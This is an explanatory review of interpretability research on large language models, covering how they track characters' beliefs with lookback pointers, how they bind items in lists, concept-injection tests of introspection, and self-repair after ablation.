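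The model uses these IDs through what the team calls a lookback. It copies the same reference to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token, the address, sits next to information that may be useful later (the payload). The copy at the later token is the pointer. An attention head at the later token turns the pointer into a query that matches the key made from the address, so the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload to the later one.

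To answer what Carla believes the cup contains, the model needs two lookbacks:

| Lookback | Pointer at the end of the prompt | Address at the drink token | Payload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding | Second character, second object | Second character, second object | Second drink |
| Answer | Second drink | Second drink | "coffee" |

The model reads the story before the question. Prakash and colleagues suggest that storing addresses next to useful information lets the model prepare for many possible questions without working out each answer in advance.

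### Testing the explanation

The team wrote their explanation as a short program, with a variable for each address, pointer and payload. They then tested it with interchange interventions, another name for activation patching. For each pair of prompts, they changed one variable in the program to its value on the other prompt and recorded the program's new answer. They made the corresponding patch in the language model and checked whether it gave the same answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two agree:

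$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{patched model's answer}_i = \text{changed program's answer}_i\big]$$

Each experiment uses $n = 80$ samples, which include only questions that the model answers correctly without a patch. A high score is stronger evidence when the program predicts an answer that other explanations would not.

Patching a whole residual-stream vector shows only that the relevant information is somewhere in it. To narrow this down in the 70B model, the team collected 500 vectors from the same position and applied singular value decomposition. They then trained a mask that selects some of the resulting directions. If $P$ is the projection onto the selected directions, $h_o$ is the vector from the original prompt and $h_c$ is the vector from the other prompt, the patched vector is

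$$h_{\text{new}} = P h_c + (I - P) h_o$$

Suppose the vectors have only three directions, with values (2, 5, 1) on the original prompt and (−2, 3, 4) on the other. If the mask selects the first direction, the patched vector is (−2, 5, 1).

Training adjusts the mask to raise the logit of the answer that the program predicts, with a penalty for each direction selected. The team trained each mask on 80 pairs of prompts and checked it on 80 others. Even so, directions found this way, like steering vectors, may play little part in the model's normal computation. Whole-vector patches avoid this problem because they involve no training. Both kinds of patch gave matching results in the experiments on the final token, which is reassuring.

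### An answer that belongs to neither prompt

The most telling experiment patches the final token, the colon after "Answer". The team's conference slides, *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, give this pair of prompts, shortened here:

| Prompt | Story | What does Carla believe the cup contains? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee | coffee |
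| Other | Carla fills a cup with tea, then Bob fills a bottle with water | tea |

The researchers copy the vector at the colon from the other prompt into the original. If the vector contains the drink itself, the model should answer "tea". If it contains the words "Carla" and "cup", the model should look them up in the original story and still answer "coffee". But if it contains a pointer to the first drink, the model should answer "beer", which is wrong for both prompts.

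In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, patching any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer" or its equivalent. Patching after layer 56 produced the other prompt's answer, here "tea", in all 80 cases. The final token therefore seems to hold a pointer until about layer 52, and the answer lookback replaces it with the drink by layer 56.

Unlike in the lying experiment on LLaMA-2-70b-chat, no simple transfer of the answer can explain this result.

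But the experiment doesn't show whether the vector encodes the order of the character, the object or the drink. The first character always handles the first object and the first drink, so a pointer to "first character" or "first object" would also lead to "beer". So the evidence that the model uses order is stronger than the evidence that it converts the order of the character and object into the order of the drink in a separate step.

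In a story with only two drinks, a simpler signal than a pointer, such as a general preference for the earlier drink, would have the same effect. Telling the two apart requires a story with at least three drinks.

### Layer by layer

The team located the other parts of the mechanism with similar patches. For each patch, the table lists the layers of the 70B model (out of 80) where it changed the answer as the program predicted.

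| Patched tokens | What they are thought to hold | Layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Characters and objects, with the drink tokens held fixed | Their ordering IDs | 20–34 |
| Drinks | Binding address and payload | 33–38 |
| Final token | Pointer to the drink | 34–52 |
| Final token | The drink itself | After 56 |
| Sentence about who can observe whom | Visibility ID | 10–23 |
| Question and answer | What the observer learns | After 31 |
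| Observing sentence, question and answer together | Both ends of the visibility lookback | From 10 |

For the first row, the researchers swapped the ordering IDs of the characters and objects. Carla and the cup were now first, but the coffee token still had the address "second character, second object". The pointer for Carla and the cup so matched the beer token, and the model answered "beer". When the researchers let the drink tokens update as well, the addresses changed along with the pointer, and the model mostly kept its original answer, "coffee". The program predicts both results, so this is a good check that the two copies have a common source.

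For the drink tokens, the team used a second prompt with the same two sentences in reverse order, so that beer came second. They replaced the vectors for "beer" and "coffee" with the same words' vectors from that prompt. This switched the order information without moving the words, and the model again gave the other drink.

It isn't obvious why this effect was strongest in such a narrow range. The answer lookback, which also needs an address at the drink tokens, doesn't take place until layers 52 to 56. So if the explanation is complete, switching the order information at layer 45 should still redirect the model to the wrong drink.

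### When one character can see another

Suppose Karen fills a flute with soda and Max fills a jar with coffee, and neither can observe the other. The model answers "unknown" when asked what Karen believes the jar contains. The researchers patched in activations from a story with other names and drinks, in which the first character can observe the second, and the model then answered "coffee". Coffee appears only in the original story, so the patch seems to have changed what Karen could know rather than supplied the answer directly.

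Patching the sentence about observing worked only up to layer 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Patching both sets of tokens worked from layer 10 onwards, including between layers 23 and 31, where neither patch worked alone. Prakash and colleagues explain this with a third lookback, in which the model creates a visibility ID at the sentence about observing, keeps one copy there as an address, and sends another to the question as a pointer. Between layers 23 and 31, patching only one copy leaves an address and a pointer that don't match.

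The gap could also arise without a pointer. Several heads may copy information from the sentence to the question over those eight or so layers, so a patch at the sentence would come too late for some of them and a patch at the question too early for others. Patching both would again be enough. The visibility lookback therefore has weaker support than the answer lookback, where the explanation led to a more unusual prediction.

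The payload is also uncertain. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it is the observed character's ordering ID, which the model then uses to find the right drink. To test this, they blocked attention from the second sentence about observing to earlier sentences. This damaged the result even in layers after the model had formed the characters' ordering IDs, so that sentence must collect something else that matters. They call their interpretation speculative and note that two characters are too few to settle it.

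### The same experiments at 405 and 14 billion parameters

Prakash and colleagues ran the same kinds of experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, with 80 samples each. They ran the model at 8-bit precision, compared with 16 bits for the 70B model and 32 for the 14B model. They conclude that the 405B model uses the same mechanism.

The team lacked the computing power to train masks on the 405B model, so they patched only whole residual vectors. This doesn't undermine the main result, because a vector that carried only the other prompt's answer could not make a model of any size name a drink that is wrong for both prompts. But it doesn't show whether the 405B model stores the ordering IDs in a few directions, as the 70B model does, or spreads them across much of the vector. The team also didn't match the pointer directions to particular attention heads, which they had done for the 70B model. The replication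 therefore shows that the same kinds of information reach the same tokens in the same order, but not that the two models have the same circuit.

The 14B Qwen model also behaved as the program predicts, again with whole vectors only. Qwen comes from a different developer, so the mechanism isn't specific to Llama. The mechanism also doesn't require 70 billion parameters, although the models that were too unreliable for the study may solve the task in some other way.

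Model families may differ in the details of the matching. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports that a Gemma model of 12 billion parameters matches queries with keys fairly clearly, while Llama models of 3 and 8 billion depend more on information in the keys.

### Other stories and a third character

To see whether the mechanism extends beyond their own stories, Prakash and colleagues tried BigToM, an existing benchmark that does include false beliefs. They tested only the 70B model and ran only the experiments that were possible with the benchmark's less regular stories. The layers were similar to those for their own stories, with the final token holding a pointer in layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59.

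These prompts came from unrelated stories, which helps address the doubt that the pointer in the original experiment might have encoded a drink's token position instead of its order. Stories written from one template mention their first drink at nearly the same position, but a position copied from an unrelated story would usually point to the wrong word.

However, the directions that encoded the pointer in BigToM differed significantly from those in the team's own stories. The model apparently uses different parts of the residual stream for the same purpose. A mask learned on one set of stories may therefore miss the same kind of information in another, which would be a problem for monitoring what a model represents about people's beliefs.

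The team also added a third character, object and drink. All three models could still answer when no character observed another, but none consistently solved the stories in which one did. The researchers repeated the patching only on the 14B model and only on stories without observation, and found that the same two lookbacks accounted for the answers. This is some evidence against a simple preference for the earlier or later drink, but it doesn't extend to the 70B or 405B model.

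In a 2025 study by Sclar and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0% on more varied stories that were chosen to be difficult (cited in Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*). Characters in these stories entered, left, talked to each other and moved objects. An explanation that holds for stories about two drinks may explain little about why models fail on these.

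### How much of this is about beliefs

Sahin and colleagues also studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In some of their stories, a character's belief becomes outdated. For example, Alice sees a food truck on one street, and the truck moves after she leaves. They compared these stories with others about photographs, which can also be out of date, and with short Python programs. If `a` is a list, `b = a.copy()` lets `b` keep the old contents when `a` changes, while `b = a` does not.

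They patched every head at the final token and found two largely separate groups. The first group, mainly in layers 29 to 35 (of 48), responds to whether a belief, photograph or copy is out of date, and the second, in layers 36 to 46, retrieves the answer. Individual heads in the first group had similar effects across the three tasks, with a correlation of 0.90 between beliefs and code.

The researchers then selected 22 heads from the belief task and steered them with directions learned from each of the tasks. They measured how far this moved the model towards the wrong location in belief questions, compared with random directions. Directions learned from beliefs moved the logit difference by 20.9, those from photographs by 23.2, and those from code by 15.6. Transfer was weaker in reverse, as the belief directions had only 36% of the effect of the code directions on code questions.

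So much of this model's apparent reasoning about minds is a general check on whether something is out of date. Sahin and colleagues suggest that this check selects the old or the current value, which a lookback then fetches. They don't rule out additional circuits for beliefs, and they acknowledge that with only two possible answers, they can't distinguish a pointer from a simpler bias in the queries.

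Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, reach a compatible conclusion in three models of about 7 billion parameters. Their texts either state a belief ("Anna believes the cup is blue") or leave the model to infer it from what Anna saw. In the base models, directions that controlled one kind of belief also controlled the other, with 74% to 97% of their normal effect. Changing who the character had seen reversed 99% of the inferred beliefs but hardly affected the stated ones. The lookback therefore seems to be one of two ways a belief can reach the same place in the model.

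Changing the value in that place altered the model's answers about the real colour as strongly as its answers about the character's belief, so the place doesn't mark the value as a belief. Different directions, at the position of the question, determine whether the model reports the belief or the fact.

### Position becomes unreliable in longer lists

Two drinks are an easy case for ordering IDs, because every drink is either first or last. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on lists of up to 20 groups of associated items. The models were Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 at 3, 7, 32 and 72 billion, and Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion. The tasks only required models to identify which items went together, so they did not test belief tracking.

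They considered three ways to retrieve an item, and designed pairs of prompts so that each would give a different answer after a patch:

| | Original prompt | Other prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who loves what | Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie, Tim tea | Joe ale, Ann pie, Pete jam, Tim tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer without a patch | tea | pie |

The researchers copied the final token's vector from the other prompt into the original, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. If the vector pointed to the second pair, the model should answer "jam". If it carried the name "Ann", which would be a lexical mechanism, the model should answer "ale". If it pointed directly to "pie", which the researchers call a reflexive mechanism, the model should find that word in the original list and answer "pie".

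A patch that carried the answer itself, rather than a pointer to it, would also produce "pie". To distinguish the two, the researchers used another prompt whose answer, "cod", was absent from the original list. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the same layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. The earlier vector therefore held a pointer, which had no target in the original list.

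Position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle of a 20-group list, it determined only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, so position still seemed to indicate the approximate location. The lexical and reflexive signals were sharper and usually helped the model find the right item. Position became steadily less reliable in the middle as lists grew from 3 to 20 groups. Adding filler text to the short lists did not reproduce this effect, so the number of items mattered more than the length of the text.

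Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a simple formula for the score of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups to which position, the name and the direct pointer lead. The first term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list, and the weights of the other two terms also vary with place. On a scale where 1 means that the predicted probabilities are identical to the model's, the formula scored 0.95 for Gemma 2 2B. A version that assumed the model always picks the exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. Allowing the position signal to be imprecise raised the score to about 0.76 without the other two terms, which is more than half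 of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95.

The team fitted this formula only to Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. For the larger models, including the two at 70 and 72 billion parameters, they ran the patching experiments on two of their ten tasks. In all nine models, position was strong at the ends and weaker in the middle. Within the Qwen family, position was more effective in larger models.

These results explain why the drink experiments gave such clear answers. In the coffee and tea example, a lexical signal would have produced "coffee", and a direct pointer to "tea" would have matched nothing in the original story. The model answered "beer", so position outweighed the other signals, as it generally does in very short lists. A story with 20 characters would probably require the other signals too, and Prakash and colleagues' program doesn't include them.

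The newest commercial models may also keep track of items differently. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that newer frontier models could do a task that probably requires storing several associations at a single token, while the non-frontier models in the study struggled with it.

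## Injecting concepts into the largest models: a result that has not carried over cleanly

In a concept injection experiment, researchers alter a model's activations and then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual, to test whether it can report on its own internal state. Two Claude models sometimes reported correctly. Attempts to repeat this on open models have had mixed results, and two attempts on Llama 3.1 405B seem to contradict each other.

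### The Claude experiment

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine of Anthropic's commercial models, whose sizes the company does not disclose. Lindsey first computed a steering vector for each of 50 random words. For "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the residual stream just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words.

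In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey added the vector at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply.

Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the report depends causally on the internal state and would change if the state did.
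- Internality: the model does not infer its state from text it has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in that state, and isn't just pushed towards saying a particular word.

Steering a model with a vector for "bread" makes that word more likely, and this alone might lead the model to say that it is thinking about bread. Asking the model whether anything was injected reduces this problem, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection with the answer "yes". Even so, Lindsey describes the evidence for the fourth criterion as indirect.

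At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Opus 4 did about as well. According to the web version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, none of the commercial models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection.

The effect was narrow, peaking at a layer about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1 and at injection strengths of 2 and 4. At later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without detecting an injection. Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 out of 100. When the prompt contained no explanation, only a question about whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

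In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually called the word an accident, but they did so less often if Lindsey had also injected the vector for that word before that point in the text. In Opus 4.1, this injection worked best slightly over halfway through the model and failed at the layer that was best for detecting injections, so the two kinds of report probably rely on different mechanisms.

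### Two attempts on Llama 3.1 405B

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a 2026 forum post, tested the model at 8-bit precision on a rented server with eight H100 GPUs. It injected two concepts, love and all-caps text, at layer 84 of 126, about as deep as the best layer in Claude. It ran 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength (five values from 5 to 18) and prompt framing (two versions), for a total of 400 trials, plus 40 controls for each framing.

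A trial succeeded if the reply was coherent and both claimed an injection and named the concept before any text that could have given the concept away. None of the 400 trials succeeded, and none of the 80 controls produced a false alarm. At low injection strengths the replies were coherent but didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths they named it in the middle of gibberish. Testing smaller steps in strength around the transition between these two behaviors produced no successes, nor did injecting at layers 70, 90 and 100.

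This is one person's forum post, and its 400 trials are weaker evidence than they may seem because they repeat just two concepts, and detection rates differ enormously between concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 97% for "trees" and 0% for "monuments" in Gemma 3 27B.

A much larger study of the same 405B model, Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, did find detection.

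| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Llama 405B, forum post | Llama 405B, Lederman and Mahowald |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts | 50 | 2 | 821 |
| Layers | Whole depth of the model | 70, 84, 90, 100 | 20 to 90, in steps of 10 |
| Best layer | About two thirds through | None | 30 |
| Strengths | 2 and 4 worked best | 5 to 18 | 7 to 10 in the main analysis |
| Detected and named, at best | About 20% | 0 of 400 | 12.9% |
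| False alarms | 0 of 100 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 50 |

The choice of layer probably explains much of the disagreement. Lederman and Mahowald's detection rate peaked at 31.7% at layer 30, about a quarter of the way through the model, and fell to 4.3% at layer 70. At layer 80, the model named the right concept in 0.7% of coherent replies. At that rate, 400 trials would yield about three successes on average, even if every reply were coherent. The forum post's experiment reasonably used the depth that had worked in Claude, but that depth seems to work poorly in Llama.

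Lederman and Mahowald's 12.9% also comes from more lenient scoring than Claude's 20%. They told their AI grader to accept loosely related words as correct, and they left incoherent replies out of their percentages.

The forum post lists 8-bit precision, the injection software and the small number of concepts as other possible reasons for the null result. Precision alone seems an unlikely cause, since Prakash and colleagues got the patching results they predicted from an 8-bit copy of the same model. Injection strengths are hard to compare across models because the vectors differ in length. The post's tentative explanation is that Anthropic trains its assistant differently from Meta. That may account for some of the gap between Claude and Llama, but it can't explain why Llama 405B reports injections in one study and not in the other.

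### Detecting an injection or detecting something odd

Llama 405B's wrong guesses suggest that it detects injections without identifying them. "Apple" was its most common wrong answer, at 21%, and made up 75% of Qwen3-235B's wrong answers, whichever concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Many of the correct answers therefore seem to come from ordinary steering during the reply.

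Some of the apparent detection is a tendency to say yes. At many layers, the models reported injections into another model about as often as injections into themselves. Qwen did better at layer 30, but at one injection strength it still claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it gave either of these answers, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some real sensitivity remains.

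Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and nobody touches the activations. This separates two abilities that Lindsey's design could not tell apart:

| Trial | Answer if the model detects injections | Answer if the model detects anything odd |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No manipulation | No injection | No injection |
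| Concept added to the activations | Injection | Injection |
| Prompt describes an obsession | No injection | Injection |

With only two possible answers, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced the Claude result, with few false alarms and a fair detection rate. Llama did considerably better than Claude. But both models also labelled many of the obsession prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama 70B fell to near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen 3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. The study also included Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B. Whenever a model passed the two-answer test under some wording, it failed the three-answer test.

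The reports are therefore not evidence that the models detect interventions on their activations specifically. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, the reports don't rule out introspection either, because a system could detect that its state is unusual without identifying the cause.

A more sceptical account comes from *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post that tested 14 open models. Its author measured how far an injection moved the logit for "yes" relative to "no", first on the detection question and then on factual questions such as whether the Earth is flat:

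$$\text{score} = \Delta_{\text{detection}} - \Delta_{\text{factual}}, \qquad \Delta = (\text{yes} - \text{no})_{\text{injected}} - (\text{yes} - \text{no})_{\text{normal}}$$

The average score was 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero. The proposed explanation is that injection makes a model less confident in whatever it would normally answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an injection halves every logit difference between "yes" and "no". A factual question at −12 moves to −6, and the model still says "no" nearly every time. The detection question moves from −3 to −1.5, and the chance of "yes" rises from 5% to 18%. Counting answers would suggest that the injection had affected only the detection question. Injection also tended to push confident "yes" answers towards "no", which supports this explanation.

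Lost confidence can't be the whole explanation, though, because by itself it can't raise the chance of "yes" above 50%, and Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald also found that in Llama 405B and Qwen3-235B, injection generally favoured "no" on factual questions but made "yes" more likely on the detection question.

One of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* (2026) objected that the forum post's author left the steering on while the model answered. In the paper's experiments on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the researchers injected the concept only into an earlier part of the conversation and switched the steering off before the question. The model denied any injection, but its residual stream carried a clear signal of one, which faded in the last layers. A model that reports nothing may therefore still carry the information. When the prompt included accurate information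 about how introspection might work, reports of an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, according to the abstract, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

### Tracing the mechanism by ablation

Macar and colleagues looked for the source of the reports in Gemma 3 27B, injecting concepts at layer 37 of 62. Ablating whole attention layers had little effect. The most important component was the MLP in layer 45. When they replaced its output with the average from runs without an injection, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only component whose output significantly increased claims of detection when copied from an injected run into a normal one.

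The team examined the MLPs with transcoders, separate networks that approximate an MLP with more interpretable features. They found "gate" features that promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Injection activates a very large number of earlier features, each responding weakly to certain concepts, and together these suppress the gates. In this account, the model answers "no" by default and reports an injection when that default is suppressed.

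Patching supports this. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed values into a normal run made the model claim an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates are a large part of the mechanism but not all, and there are so many earlier features that no small set of them matters much.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a task that needs no AI grader. They injected a concept at one of ten token positions and asked the model which one, with "none" as another option. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The team had selected concepts that worked well, but random vectors of the same length did not work.

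Patching revealed two groups of attention heads in each model. One group influenced whether the model reported a position at all, and the other, made up of one or two later heads, influenced which position it reported. When the two groups received outputs from injections at different positions, the model usually reported the position patched into the later heads.

Attention matters here but hardly at all in Gemma 3 27B, perhaps because the tasks differ. A concept injected at a single earlier token can affect the answer only through attention. No study appears to have traced either mechanism in a model of 70 billion parameters or more.

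### Size and training

Lindsey suggests that introspection improves with general capability, because Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best. But among the other Claude models, performance did not closely follow capability. Among open models, Llama 3.1 70B passed the two-answer test, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is almost the same size, hardly ever reported an injection.

The evidence that training matters is more direct because it comes from comparisons within a single model. Before assistant training, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also followed OLMo-3.1-32B through its published training stages. Training it to imitate good replies was not enough for it to distinguish injections from controls, and it began to do so only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and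 worse replies.

Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. When they instead added one trained vector, detection of new concepts rose by 75 percentage points, without any false alarms. Either change raised detection in this 27B model by more than the gap between Claude's 20% and the forum post's 0%.

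Small models can also learn to report injected concepts. The 7B model in *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) learned to name them, including some it had not seen in training. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected a direction associated with pain into models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-32B never named it in 2,880 trials, although a simple classifier could detect it in the activations. With a small trained add-on, the 7B and 8B models reported it correctly on every new task.

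Larger models may still have some advantage. Qwen3-235B detected more injections than Gemma 3 27B under several prompts, and still did when it had to answer in a rigid format. A general shift towards "yes" explained the whole effect in the small models tested in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), though this may not be true of larger ones. But the models in these comparisons differ in training as well as size. So far, training, injection layer and prompt wording account for more of the differences between studies than size does.

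## Whether larger models are harder to localize: comparisons across sizes

Most explanations of 70B models are partial, and several experiments gave results that nobody could explain. These problems may come from the models' size, but they may also come from the tasks and prompts, which differ from those used in studies of small models, or from patching components one at a time, which has faults in small models too. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need to apply the same method to models of different sizes, preferably models trained on the same data.

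### The same circuits from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, with 154 snapshots of each model saved during training. They traced circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At 6.9 and 12 billion, they measured only performance, because tracing circuits would have taken too much compute.

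The models did four simple tasks: the repeated-names task, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, completing a year so that a war ends after it began, and matching a verb to its subject. For each snapshot, the team used a gradient-based approximation to score every connection between components, then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

On the names task, the 70M model never learned the task, but every model from 160 million parameters up used much the same algorithm as GPT-2 small. The known types of head generally accounted for more than half of the measured effect at each of the algorithm's three steps, and for more than 70% at the last step. The models differed in small ways. For example, the 160M model lacked one type of head that the larger models used to detect the repeated name.

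The heads themselves changed during training. In the 160M model, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance held steady. Circuits in larger models were more stable.

Circuits also grew with model size. The correlation between parameter count and the number of heads and MLPs in the circuit was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. Larger models had more heads performing the same role, which is some of the best evidence that behaviours are spread across more components as models grow.

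But this evidence is about the number of heads in a circuit, not their share of the model's total. Pythia 70M has 48 heads and Pythia 2.8B has 1,024, so a circuit could grow tenfold between them and still take up a smaller share of the larger model. Parameter count is also a poor guide to the number of heads, since Pythia 1B has 128 and Pythia 160M has 144.

A 70B model is 25 times larger than the largest one in which Tigges and colleagues traced circuits. Their results make it reasonable to expect a 70B model to use the same algorithm for the same simple task, but they give little idea of how many attention heads would carry it out. They also warn that trends may differ on harder tasks, which allow a greater variety of algorithms. The results are therefore least useful for behaviours that small models lack, such as those in the Chinchilla and lying studies.

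### How one component makes up for another

Self-repair is a likely cause of messy results at any size. Suppose that heads A and B both copy the right name, but B does little of this while A is working. With invented numbers for what each adds to the logit difference:

| Removed | A adds | B adds | Everything else adds | Logit difference | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | |
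| A | 0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Head A's direct effect is 2.0, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.8 because head B then adds 1.2 more. When the heads are removed one at a time, their effects seem to total 1.3, but removing both lowers the output by 2.5.

A drop of 0.8 can also arise without any backup. Suppose instead that a later component, C, subtracts 1.2 whenever A's output is present. Removing A also stops C's subtraction, so the model loses 2.0 and regains 1.2. Removing A and C together still produces a drop of only 0.8. In this case the small drop accurately measures A's net contribution, whereas in the first case it hides a second head doing the same job.

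*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports two ways in which later layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model compensate when an earlier layer is removed. Using 1,209 factual prompts, the researchers replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

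The response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in how much the later layers compensated. Nearly all the compensation at that depth came from MLPs suppressing the model's prediction less. Wang and colleagues had suspected that GPT-2 small developed backup heads because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so compensation can develop without it.

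Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on ordinary text and, for each head, examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The models partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied erratically. For the same head, there could be almost no compensation on one token and more than the original loss on another.

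Some of the repair came from the model's final normalization step rather than from other heads or MLPs. The model divides the residual stream by its size before computing the logits. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so everything that remains counts for slightly more. If the divisor falls by 2%, a lead of 10 logits grows by about 0.2. On average, this offset around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though the figure is rough because the researchers had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. Setting a head's output to zero can change the divisor especially strongly, which is another reason to prefer replacing it with a value from a different text.

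A few neurons often accounted for much of the remaining compensation. When the researchers removed one late attention head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP offset at least a tenth of the head's effect in over 40% of cases. In a smaller model, the neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt.

Rushing and Nanda think that circuit searches can mostly tolerate self-repair. A search only has to separate important heads from unimportant ones, and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after partial repair. Borderline heads are more likely to be misclassified.

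### Whether the repair was there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair is usually damping that also operates when nothing has been removed. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They gradually reduced the signal in these neurons and measured how later components responded.

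Of the 81 later components that the team tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on only when the signal was lost would stay flat and then jump. Of those 68, 52 opposed the main neurons in the way C opposes A. The team had picked components that write words related to truth or falsity, so the ratio may not hold more widely. The team also attributes at most 4.5% of the response to the change in scaling, compared with 30% in the earlier study. The difference is probably in part because altering a neuron or two changes the size of the residual stream much less than removing a whole head.

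Layers also correct each other in normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, layers partly reverse what the previous layer has just written. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so some differences between GPT-2 small and a 70B Llama model may come from the model family rather than size.

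### Self-repair can get weaker with size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models and found that the larger ones had less backup. On the repeated-names task, they removed the heads that copy the right name and compared the models at the point where this had removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. If backup increased with size instead, ablation would become less informative as models grew.

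| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct contribution removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Restored by the rest of the model | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Change in the final logit difference | +0.05 | −0.38 |
| Normally subtracted by suppressing heads | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The two models start from similar logit differences, a little over 4, so the damage is comparable. The smaller model restored slightly more than it had lost, whereas the larger one restored about a quarter of its loss.

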